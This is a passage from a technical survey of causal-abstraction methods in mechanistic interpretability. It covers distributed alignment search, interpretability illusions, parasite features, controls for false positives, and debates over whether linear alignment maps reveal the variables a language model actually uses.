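A large subspace can also fail. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Dalton compared two versions of the model, one taken after supervised fine-tuning and the final one, which had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning.

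The two four-digit additions in each pair differed in the carry entering one column. Dalton chose the pairs so that exchanging this carry should change only one digit of the answer. The search used 1,024 pairs for training and 256 for choosing among layers, positions and random starts. The chosen map was tested on a further 64 pairs.

| | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
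| Learned k, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Exact predicted answer on new pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| All other digits unchanged | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The accuracies correspond to one pair and eight pairs out of 64. Each subspace has about 4.2 million free parameters, roughly 4,000 per training pair, which is more than enough to fit details that don't carry over to new problems.

Too small a k is unlikely to explain the failure, because even a random subspace of this size would, on average, move a linearly stored variable slightly more than halfway to its source value. The subspace sizes also don't show that the carry takes up half of the stream, because we can't infer how many dimensions a variable occupies from a subspace that fails to control it.

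Dalton also tried replacing whole activations at up to eight consecutive tokens. The best setting never produced the full predicted answer on 64 new pairs, and in 92% of cases it left all the other digits unchanged. Exchanging more coordinates at those positions therefore seems unlikely to help. Linear probes could read the incoming carry with 71–74% accuracy at the end of the prompt, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. The activations therefore contain some information about the carry, but Dalton could not use it to control the answer with these interventions. Dalton notes that the carry may be encoded non-linearly or across many places, but that the failure could equally be due to the choice of sites, the search or the assumption that the model uses a carry variable. The last possibility fits the evidence from Llama, which may also add without a separate carry.

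### Random subspaces and untrained networks

The simplest control for a given k is a random subspace of the same size. When Wu and colleagues replaced their learned rotation with a random one, IIA at one of the best sites fell from 0.83 to 0.53, near the baseline of about 0.50, so the learned directions clearly mattered. But this test is easy to pass when the subspace is only 5–10% of the space, because exchanging a random subspace of that size moves a variable only 5–10% of the way.

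The test becomes much harder near k = d/2. Suppose the base and source activations differ along only one direction, and the network changes its answer once the activation has moved halfway from base to source. With d = 4,096, swapping a random subspace would almost never change the answer at 1,900 dimensions but almost always would at 2,200. Real activations differ in many directions, which would make this transition more gradual.

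Running the search on an untrained network tests how much DAS can achieve when the network has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues kept the input of an untrained equality network at 16 numbers and widened its hidden layer. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but IIA rose when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. They concluded that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviours from random structure. The result for wide layers makes that conclusion less reassuring, because it suggests that even a linear map can make a network with enough random structure appear to implement part of an algorithm. Flexible non-linear maps produced a stronger effect of this kind on the same kind of task.

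Wu and colleagues ran the same check on an untrained LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. IIA reached 69% at some tokens, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. The learned exchange mostly pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them. IIA fell to 0% on every robustness check that the trained model had passed, such as adding irrelevant text to the prompt. It also fell to 0% on a second untrained model with different random weights. An untrained baseline is therefore most useful when the analyst also tests it on changed inputs.

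### Arbitrary labels in CausalGym

Arora and colleagues measured how much of DAS's success comes from its freedom to change the output. In one of their tasks, the model is given "The author near the senators" and should continue with "is", while "The authors near the senators" should be followed by "are". They trained a single direction on 400 such pairs and tested it on 100 others. The score is a log odds-ratio that measures how far the exchange shifts the odds from the base's word to the source's word, where zero means no effect.

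For the control, they kept the same two groups of sentences but replaced the correct words with "dog" and "give". No language model should have a mechanism that links a singular subject to "dog". They then subtracted the effect on this control task from the effect on the real one and called the difference selectivity. The table compares DAS with the direction of a linear probe in four models from the Pythia suite.

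| Model size | DAS, effect | Probe, effect | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS has by far the larger effect in every model, but the probe is more selective in models with 160 million parameters or more. In the largest model, even the difference between the two groups' average activations is more selective than DAS, at 2.85. A random direction has almost no effect in any model, at 0.05 or less, so comparing DAS only with a random direction would not have revealed the problem.

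DAS's selectivity is about 47% of its effect in the smallest model and 25% in the largest, while the residual stream widens from 128 to 4,096 dimensions. We would expect this drop if extra dimensions give a single direction more freedom, but other properties of the models also change with size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

The control makes only the output words arbitrary. It leaves the two groups of sentences intact, so the direction can still capture a real distinction between singular and plural. The separability argument raises a different concern, that a direction could fit meaningless groups. To test for that, an analyst could assign the sentences to two groups at random, repeat the search, and compare IIA on the training pairs with IIA on new ones.

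### A curve that rises only at large k

Suppose IIA on new inputs stays near chance up to k = 1,000 and reaches 95% at k = 2,500, in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. The variable might need that many dimensions, since a word's identity can take many, and numbers that lie on several circles need more than one or two. But the best subspace for addition in Llama had only sixteen dimensions, and a true-or-false variable stored linearly should need far fewer than a thousand.

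A more ordinary explanation is that the exchange has begun to copy most of the source. The analyst can check this by plotting the IIA of random subspaces on the same axes. If it rises at about the same k, the search has found nothing specific to the variable. This comparison would also be useful for Sutter and colleagues' experiments on Pythia, because the orthogonal maps they fitted exchanged half of the coordinates.

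If the DAS curve rises well before the random one but levels off at the score of the whole-vector exchange, the input pairs may be too easy. The analyst then needs pairs for which copying everything gives the wrong answer. Mueller and colleagues' multiple-choice questions include such pairs. Both the letters and the position of the right answer differ within each pair, so copying the source's whole answer produces the wrong letter.

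The strongest evidence for a compact variable is a curve of IIA against k that reaches a high value at small k, plateaus, and falls as k approaches d. The fall shows that exchanging a larger subspace disturbs variables that exchanging the smaller one did not. A curve that is still rising at k = d/2 does not provide this evidence, and researchers should not report the k at its peak as the size of the variable.

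## Testing a linear alignment for false positives

DAS can find a rotation whose subspace has the right effect on a network's output, even though the network does not use that subspace as the algorithm describes. Controls on the size of the subspace catch some of these false positives, but others appear even when the subspace is a single direction and there is plenty of data.

### A swap that works for the wrong reason

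*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes a number x, computes the hidden activations (x, 0, x) and multiplies them by the output weights (0, 2, 1). The output is x, which comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit also contains x, but its output weight is zero. The second unit could change the output, but it is zero for every input.

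Suppose we exchange the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source:

- The difference between source and base is (4, 0, 4), and its dot product with the direction is 4/√2.
- Multiplying the direction by this number gives (2, 2, 0).
- The new activation is (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is always the source's number, so the IIA is 100%. But the exchange doesn't change the third unit. It takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which has no effect on the output, and adds half of it to the second, which is normally zero. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. A larger exchange reveals it, because copying both of the first two units from the source gives (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

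### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification task. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 output a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing.

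The researchers used DAS to find one direction for name position in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. They measured IIA and the percentage of the logit difference between the two names that each exchange removed. If an exchange removes 100% of the difference, the model on average no longer prefers the right name.

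They also split each direction into two parts. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations, but its output matrix has only 768 rows, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on later computation. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, and the rest form its row space. Every part of the residual stream can affect some later layer, so for directions there they used the query matrices of three name-copying heads instead.

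| What the exchange copies | MLP: logit difference removed | MLP: IIA | Residual stream: logit difference removed | Residual stream: IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect after its null-space part is removed, and copying the whole residual-stream activation also works. The MLP direction, by contrast, loses most of its effect after the part that cannot affect the output is removed, and copying the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in its original answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect doesn't depend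 on what the layer learned.

They found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. Copying the activation along one such direction from "The Colosseum is in" could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared without the direction's null-space part.

### What the reply establishes

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments*, deny that these are illusions. They show that the direction (0, 0, 1), which carries the signal in the small network, also overlaps the null space of the output weights. Its row-space component is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and exchanging along that vector alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. A test that penalises null-space overlap would therefore reject the correct direction.

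The figure of 1.8 comes from using the short vector without rescaling it. Rescaling it to length 1, as an orthogonal exchange requires, gives an output of 5. The illusory direction also gives 5 when its row-space part is rescaled, because the network has only one output and every row-space part is therefore a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than the faithful direction's 1.8. The small network therefore supports the general point that null-space overlap proves little by itself. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the row space of the MLP's output matrix has 768 dimensions.

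Wu and colleagues' objection about accuracy is stronger. IIA in the MLP was at most 4.2%, while GPT-2 answers correctly 91.6% of the time, so they read the result as a failure to find anything. They point out that an intervention can remove half of the logit difference without changing an answer, for instance by lowering a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. In their own replication, IIA was about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so an analyst who relied on IIA would have discarded the MLP direction. They also object that each direction for a fact was trained and tested on a single pair of prompts, which shows only that some direction can make the model return the source's answer.

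Makelov and colleagues anticipate the point about accuracy and answer that a circuit often has several components that contribute to one signal, and that three with this much effect would together change the prediction. They also concede that whether a direction is illusory depends on the choice of units. Rotating the small network's hidden layer can make the illusory direction take the role of the third unit. In GPT-2, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream, which they think would give a less principled explanation.

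The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and write the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper. In that version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) write that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset, and that exchanges in the residual stream are safer.

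Makelov and colleagues showed that an exchange can move the output in the right direction through a path the network doesn't normally use, and the result with random weights is hard to explain otherwise. They did not produce a false direction with a high IIA on new inputs.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* provides such cases in the residual stream. Sutter and colleagues consider two directions in activation space. A separating direction distinguishes two groups of inputs, and a steering direction changes the output when activations move along it. If an alignment map uses the separating direction to push activations along an unrelated steering direction, it has found a parasite feature.

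Their thought experiment starts with an English language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. We add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, with no outgoing weights, so the model's behavior doesn't change. But if a map reads this neuron and writes along the model's direction for verb number, the subject's gender determines whether the model uses "is" or "are".

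In Makelov and colleagues' construction, the separating direction has no effect on the output and the steering direction is normally inactive. A parasite feature requires neither property. The model may use the separating direction for another task, and the steering direction may vary on ordinary inputs, as long as the model does not connect the two directions. Sutter and colleagues don't formally define this lack of connection, but they say it should usually be enough that the two concepts are unrelated in the training data, or that moving along one direction doesn't affect the decision made along the other.

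### When a linear map can join the directions

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can join the two directions under three conditions. Let the separating direction p and the steering direction q be non-parallel unit vectors, with activations measured from a suitable centre.

- **Separation of inputs:** activations in one group have a dot product with p above t, and those in the other group have one below −t.
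- **Steering:** the network gives one answer whenever the dot product with q is above s, and the other whenever it is below −s.
- **Sufficient separation:** each group is narrow along p compared with the distance between the groups, and activations are not too close to the steering thresholds.

If p and q are perpendicular, the map reads along p and writes along p + λq. The factor λ converts a difference along p into a push along q. An exchange between groups has to push the activation past the opposite steering threshold, while an exchange within a group must not push it past any threshold. Let m be the largest distance of an activation from zero along q, g the smallest distance from an activation to a steering threshold, and r the largest spread of a group along p. Then λ must satisfy

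(m + s)/(2t) < λ < g/r.

The third condition ensures that such a λ exists. Suppose the groups lie between 1 and 1.2 and between −1.2 and −1 along p, all activations lie within 0.1 of zero along q, and the steering thresholds are 1 and −1. Then λ can be anything between 0.55 and 4.5. With λ = 1, an exchange between groups pushes the activation by at least 2, which changes the answer. An exchange within a group pushes it by at most 0.2, which is too little to change the answer.

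The proof shows that an exchange within a group leaves the network's answer unchanged. An exact causal abstraction also requires the network to agree with the algorithm before any intervention. A model that adds correctly meets this requirement for an addition algorithm, but an English model does not meet it for a rule that links gender to verb number.

Because a rotation reads and writes along the same vector, we can't choose λ. When that vector is halfway between p and q, a difference along p produces a change about half as large along q. The theorem for rotations therefore requires t to be larger than m + s, and a group's spreads along p and q to add up to less than 2g. In the example, t is 1 and m + s is 1.1, so the guarantee narrowly fails to apply. It would apply if the groups started at 2 and −2. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a rotation may still find a parasite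 feature when they aren't met.

### Gender, verb number and a carry worth three

Sutter and colleagues used a class of maps only slightly larger than rotations. They rotated the whole activation, applied an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and exchanged one of those two. For comparison, they exchanged a single direction found with an ordinary rotation.

They first trained the maps to make gender control verb number in Pythia-1B, so that the verb would be "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter". They trained on 400 pairs and tested on 50 new ones. The larger class of maps had a strong effect across layers, and rotations had a weaker but noticeable one.

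In Qwen2 1.5B, the exchange multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 with the larger class and about 8 with rotations, each in its best layer. In GPT-2 Medium, both multiplied the odds by about 12. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotation in GPT-2 Medium had found a parasite feature. It probably had, since a model competent in English should have no variable that links gender to verb number.

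The carried digit is a more worrying case because researchers had proposed it as a real variable. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction found by rotation could not reliably exchange the carried digit, but a map from the larger class could. Sutter and colleagues trained that map on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

They then trained the same kind of map to make the carry worth a number other than 10. With a carry worth 3, for example, removing the carry from 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 39. For every number from 1 to 9, the map was right at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 3, so the success with 10 is little evidence that the model has a carry variable. This fits the evidence that Llama adds numbers on circles.

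### Mapping the output

An analyst who gets a high IIA can start by examining the subspace. Sutter and colleagues did this by moving activations to points across the two-dimensional plane they had found with their map and recording how the output changed. They also marked where ordinary inputs fall in the plane.

For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects each fell in the region that produces their own verb form. For gender and for the carry, the two groups of inputs separated along one diagonal, in a region where the output did not change. The output changed along the other diagonal.

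This suggests a simpler test that needs no picture. If all ordinary inputs lie where the output doesn't change, copying both coordinates from the source should have no effect, even though copying one seemed to work. Copying both had no effect in Makelov and colleagues' small network or in GPT-2's MLP. An analyst can therefore exchange activations along both the reading and the writing direction and check whether the effect remains.

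Mapping a plane can miss a parasite feature that depends on a direction outside the plane, and it is impractical for a subspace with hundreds of dimensions. The enlarged exchange can also fail when the alignment is not a false positive, if the added direction contains another variable.

### Comparing the two directions

The next check is whether the direction that separates the two groups of inputs is also the one that affects the output. A linear probe, or the difference between the groups' average activations, estimates the separating direction, and the gradient of the output estimates the direction that affects it.

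Makelov and colleagues made a similar comparison for name position in GPT-2. They took the gradient of the name-copying heads' attention scores, which gives the direction that changes those scores fastest. Its cosine similarity with the residual-stream direction from DAS was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Both directions also separated the inputs well. This is much better evidence than the exchange alone, because the gradient comes from components that other experiments had already linked to the task.

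A low similarity suggests a false positive but doesn't prove one, because overlapping features can require different directions for reading and writing. A high similarity doesn't rule one out, because parasite features don't require perpendicular directions, and two concepts that often occur together in the data may have similar directions without being the same variable. The gradient also describes only small changes, while an exchange may move the activation a long way.

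### Removing the subspace

If the network needs a variable for a task, removing its subspace should reduce accuracy. When Sutter and colleagues removed the plane they had found for the carry, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes gave an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials. The plane could control the answer, but the model hardly needed it for addition.

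The analyst should remove the whole plane, because removing only the exchanged direction can make an illusory direction look essential. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, removing the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from (1, 0, 1) gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output drops from 1 to 0. Removing the whole plane, which the first two units span, gives (0, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

Ablation can also make a real variable look unimportant, since the network may store a second copy or later layers may compensate. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the small drop as strong evidence rather than proof. A large drop may also come from another variable in the same subspace. The check can't be used when the model doesn't do the task, as with gender and verb number.

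### Testing new inputs and false rules

Testing the map on new inputs shows whether it has memorised its training pairs. For facts about entities such as cities, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates a test on new entities in familiar sentences from a test on familiar entities in new sentences. A map could pass one and fail the other, so an analyst should run both.

But a parasite feature can also generalise. In another experiment on Llama, Sutter and colleagues used reviews such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". They trained a map to make the topic control the sentiment, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On words not used to train the map, exchanging the topic made the intended sentiment about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The map had learned a general link between topic and sentiment that the model doesn't use for this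 task.

Training on a deliberately false rule can expose this problem. The carry worth 3 is a good example because it keeps the inputs and the two groups the same but changes the required effect. If the search succeeds about as well with the false rule, its success with the proposed rule provides little evidence about the network. If the search fails with the false rule, the analyst has ruled out only that rule, since the proposed effect may still happen to have a convenient steering direction.

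### Checking that other variables stay fixed

An exchange can change the right variable and several others with it. RAVEL measures this with two scores. Suppose the variable is a city's continent, the base is about Paris and the source is about Tokyo:

- The **cause score** is the share of exchanges that change the target to the source's value, so that "Paris is in the continent of" leads to "Asia".
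- The **isolation score** is the share that leave another attribute at its base value, so that "People in Paris speak" still leads to "French". Huang and colleagues average this share over all the other attributes.

The disentanglement score is the average of the two. RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The table gives the scores for Llama 2 7B as percentages, using the best layer for each method.

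| Method | New entities | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS trained on both scores | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Standard DAS trains only for the cause score, so the analyst has to measure isolation separately. For example, intervening on the subspace that DAS found for continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Training for both scores reduced these side effects. Larger subspaces generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score.

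Even with this training, Huang and colleagues could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. This may reflect how the model organises its knowledge. If the model infers a city's language from its country, then changing the country should also change the language, and a correct alignment would score low on isolation. The analyst therefore has to use the algorithm to decide which variables should stay fixed when another changes.

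The isolation score covers only the attributes tested, and a parasite feature can pass. In the thought experiment with the added neuron, the exchange changes the verb's number and could leave everything else unchanged. The analyst can also test for other effects that a real variable should have. For example, exchanging a real gender variable should change a later "he" to "she" as well as the form of a verb.

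### Checking whether activations leave their normal range

Finally, the analyst can compare the activations after an exchange with those the network produces on ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant, Han and colleagues, shows why they often differ. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Every such exchange stays inside the region of ordinary activations only if that region is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

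Grant and colleagues measured the shift with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. Activations produced by Boundless DAS, sparse autoencoder reconstruction and edits based on average differences were each farther from ordinary activations than two samples of ordinary activations were from each other.

An intervention that pushes activations outside their normal range can be harmless, for instance if the change lies in the null space of everything that follows, but it is a problem when it activates a path that ordinary inputs never use. Grant and colleagues built a small ReLU network in which adding the average difference between two classes changes the answer as intended. But for one of the inputs, the change in the answer comes entirely from a hidden unit that is zero for every ordinary input of either class.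 They recommend checking for units that become active only during the intervention.

They also added a penalty to the search that keeps each new activation close to the average of ordinary activations with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced this distance without lowering IIA. In tests on artificial data, alignments that kept activations closer to the normal range tended to work better on a different set of classes.

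A large distance is a reason to look more closely at the alignment, not to reject it, because exchanges of real variables can also leave the normal range. The distance can be small even when an exchange changes one important direction among thousands. It can also be small when the alignment relies on a parasite feature whose steering direction is active on ordinary inputs. For example, an exchange that moves a sentence about a woman into the region for plural verbs may produce an activation much like those for ordinary plural sentences. The analyst should therefore compare it with activations for singular feminine subjects as well as with the whole dataset.

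## Stating what linearity assumes and what it shows

A linear alignment can pass every check for false positives and still depend on the analyst's decision to try only linear maps. Critics can call that decision arbitrary. Linear maps are convenient, most evidence that representations are linear comes from linear tools, and a failed linear search does not show whether a variable is absent or encoded non-linearly.

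### Linear maps as a convenience

A single matrix describes a rotation, and its transpose inverts it. A non-linear map needs an invertible architecture, and the analyst has to choose its depth and width. Neuroscientists also usually rely on linear maps, matching brain recordings to a computational model by linear regression, as Geiger and colleagues note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Some neuroscientists now consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, and others consider them needlessly restrictive.

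Researchers may choose linear maps because they are convenient, but convenience doesn't determine how well the maps score. Rotations failed for the carried digit in Llama, though they were just as easy to fit there. A developer who wants to change one variable while a model is running may need an edit that one fixed matrix can carry out. Ease of computation is then a good reason to use a linear map, but it isn't evidence of how the network stores the variable.

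### Linear evidence from linear tools

A more serious objection is that assuming linearity is circular. Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, game playing, truthfulness and syntax, all of which assume that a linear map will find the relevant variables if they exist. Sutter and colleagues ask what we can learn from causal abstraction about how networks encode information if its methods already assume an answer. If researchers also publish their successes and abandon the searches that fail, networks will look more linear in the literature than they are.

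The best reply is that a method can assume linearity and still fail. Park and colleagues found no common direction for the relation between a thing and its part. In the Othello model, linear probes could not read a disc's colour reliably until Nanda and colleagues redefined the variable. A defender of linearity could keep redefining variables after each failure, so a new definition should count only if it leads to a prediction that could also fail.

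Tests that use only linear tools still can't show whether other maps would do better. Sutter and colleagues suggest comparing the results of different classes of map. The table is a rough guide to this comparison, with all scores measured on new inputs.

| Linear map | RevNet | RevNet on an untrained copy | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High IIA | About the same | Low IIA | A linear map is enough |
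| Low IIA | High IIA | High IIA | The RevNet does the computation itself |
| Low IIA | High IIA | Low IIA | The variable may have a non-linear form |
| Low IIA | Low IIA | Low IIA | The variable is absent from this site, or both searches failed |

Every row needs further checks, because a parasite feature can give a high linear score and a RevNet can learn a rule that the network does not use. Real results may also fall between the rows. On unseen names in Pythia, for example, the rotation did reasonably well but not as well as the RevNet, which failed only on the untrained model. This suggests that a linear map can capture much of the variable, but perhaps not all of it.

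### Absent or non-linear

A linear search succeeds only if the variable exists, the analyst has chosen the right site, a linear map can isolate the variable there, and gradient descent finds that map. A low score shows that at least one of these conditions has failed, but not which one. Exposing a false positive doesn't rule out the variable either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues point out that a model may still have it in a non-linear form. They recommend trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, with careful checks for parasite features.

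Other classes of map have the same problem. The RevNets missed the first object's identity in the equality task, although the activations still contained it. Removing all restrictions doesn't help, because then every algorithm that solves the task would count as present. So an analyst has to choose a class of maps before concluding that a network lacks a variable.

### Two readings of 60%

The choice of linear maps can be understood as empirical or conventional. On the empirical reading, a linear result depends on the claim, which can be false, that the network stores the variable in a linear subspace. On the conventional reading, the class of maps is part of what "implements" means, and the analyst chooses it for a purpose. Sutter and colleagues' terminology is compatible with the conventional reading, since they call an abstraction that uses linear maps a "linear abstraction".

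Suppose an analyst searches for a true-or-false variable at layer 12 of a language model. Half of the interchange interventions should change the model's answer, so doing nothing would score 50%. The best rotation scores 60% on new inputs, and a RevNet scores 95%.

| | Empirical reading | Conventional reading |
|---|---|---|
| How to report the 60% | "If the model stores this variable linearly at layer 12, it probably does not use it as the algorithm describes." | "We found no rotation under which layer 12 reliably implements the algorithm." |
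| What the RevNet's 95% means | The model may store the variable non-linearly, so the "if" may be false | The model may implement the algorithm under RevNets, which is a separate result |
| What the analyst has to justify | The belief that this model stores this variable linearly | The purpose for which rotations are the right class |

The conventional report is shorter, but it needs a purpose to be interesting. If the purpose is to control the variable with one fixed matrix, a score of 60% means that the control doesn't work, regardless of the RevNet's score.

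An analyst can go wrong by switching between the readings. The analyst can defend using only rotations as a convention, but then can't conclude from the 60% that the model lacks the variable, because that conclusion requires the empirical claim.

On either reading, 60% is only the best score the search found, and a better rotation may exist. Very different results can also average to 60%. The exchange might be right for 60% of the pairs where the answer should change and 60% of those where it should stay the same. Or it might be right for 20% of the first kind and 100% of the second, in which case it usually leaves the answer unchanged. The analyst should report accuracy separately for the two kinds of pairs.

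A purpose can determine the class of maps, so choosing one by convention need not be arbitrary. Zaghw and colleagues, for example, derived their class from the aim of preserving every abstraction built on known blocks. A map outside this class breaks at least one such abstraction but may preserve the one an analyst cares about, so an analyst who needs only that one can justify using a larger class.

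### Rocks, walls and networks

Philosophers have had a similar debate about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. As Shagrir recounts, Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. John Searle made the related claim in 1992 that the wall behind him implements the word processor Wordstar.

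Suppose an automaton passes through the states A, B, A, B while a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock also passes through A, B, A, B. A different definition would match the rock to a different automaton.

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) argues that Putnam's reasoning fails. The definition above covers only what the rock actually did, whereas an automaton's rules also determine what would have happened from other states. He also uses automata whose states have several components and requires a separate part of the physical system for each component. The causal relations between these parts must match the automaton's rules. He concludes that implementing a given automaton then places "a very strong constraint on the system".

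Interchange interventions test something close to what Chalmers required, but an unrestricted alignment map lets the analyst decide what counts as a part. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted maps as an even stronger argument of this kind than the earlier ones. Chalmers's condition is hard to satisfy only if something else limits how we can divide the system into parts, and restricting alignment maps to a particular class is one way to set that limit.

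### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept this consequence. They allow that a network can implement an algorithm relative to any class of maps, including the unrestricted one, because the alignment always shows how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they say that some true claims of this kind don't explain much.

If we only wanted to explain one fixed behaviour of one network at one time, they think we could hardly ask for more than such an alignment. We usually want more, because we have seen only a sample of what the network does, we may want to predict how further training will change it, and we often have only a vague idea of where a task such as "summarise this text" begins and ends. A good explanation should therefore help us predict what the network will do in new circumstances.

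Geiger and colleagues think the algorithm's variables should correspond to something "native" to the system, meaning that the system's own processing gives them the right values on new inputs. For example, a network that compares prices in dollars might set the same internal variable when the prices are in Turkish lira. An alignment built only to fit the dollar prices gives no reason to expect this. They suggest this requirement may partly justify linear maps, but they expect some networks to need more complicated ones. They do not give a precise test for whether a variable is native, and they think finding out will require understanding how the system learns.

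Their position combines the two readings. Implementation is relative to a class of maps, as on the conventional reading, but whether an alignment explains anything depends on facts about the network. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, which is closer to the empirical reading. An analyst with reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant features linearly may restrict the map to linear functions. Otherwise, the analyst has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for doing so.

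The 2025 position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the search space of alignment maps "essentially unconstrained" and argues that linguistic theory can supply explicit constraints that experiments could refute. Its case studies come from phonology (speech sounds) and morphology (word structure). For example, English distinguishes "b" from "p" and "d" from "t" by voicing, so an analyst could require a single map for voicing to work on both pairs. This would rule out many maps that fit only one pair, but it would not favour linear maps, because a non-linear map could also meet this requirement.

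### Several algorithms in one network

Even a very narrow class of maps can leave several explanations standing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or. They then tested two algorithms for the task:

- Check whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, and answer 1 if both conditions hold.
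- Check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either condition holds.

Testing every assignment of the algorithms' variables to groups of neurons revealed 159 alignments with 100% IIA, including some for each algorithm. The median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to about 3,700 in networks with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment.

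These alignments used only neurons, and each is a special case of a rotation, so restricting the map to linear functions can't guarantee a unique answer. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more component.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models, since the networks were tiny and the task had only four possible inputs. The number of explanations fell when the same network had to compute up to four logical functions at once, so networks that have to compute more with the same neurons may have fewer possible explanations. But the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 subnetworks that each reproduced those layers' behaviour.

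On the conventional reading, these results do not contradict each other, because one network can implement two algorithms relative to the same class of maps. They are a bigger problem for someone who wants to know which algorithm the network really uses. Méloux and colleagues say that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control the network, and they recommend stating that aim explicitly. Physicists similarly work with both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

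### Predicting when a model will fail

If linear maps find variables that a network really uses, those variables should help predict its behaviour on inputs that played no part in the search. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this with Llama 3 8B Instruct. They tried to predict whether the model would answer correctly after a change that should not matter, such as a different currency or names from another language. Their most successful method works as follows:

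1. Use DAS on ordinary inputs to find the subspace for one of the algorithm's variables, such as which of two names is the right answer.
2. Run the model on a test input that has been changed, and record the value in that subspace.
3. Copy this value into several ordinary inputs that the model answers correctly.
4. Measure how often the model then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The higher this share, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the test input was right.

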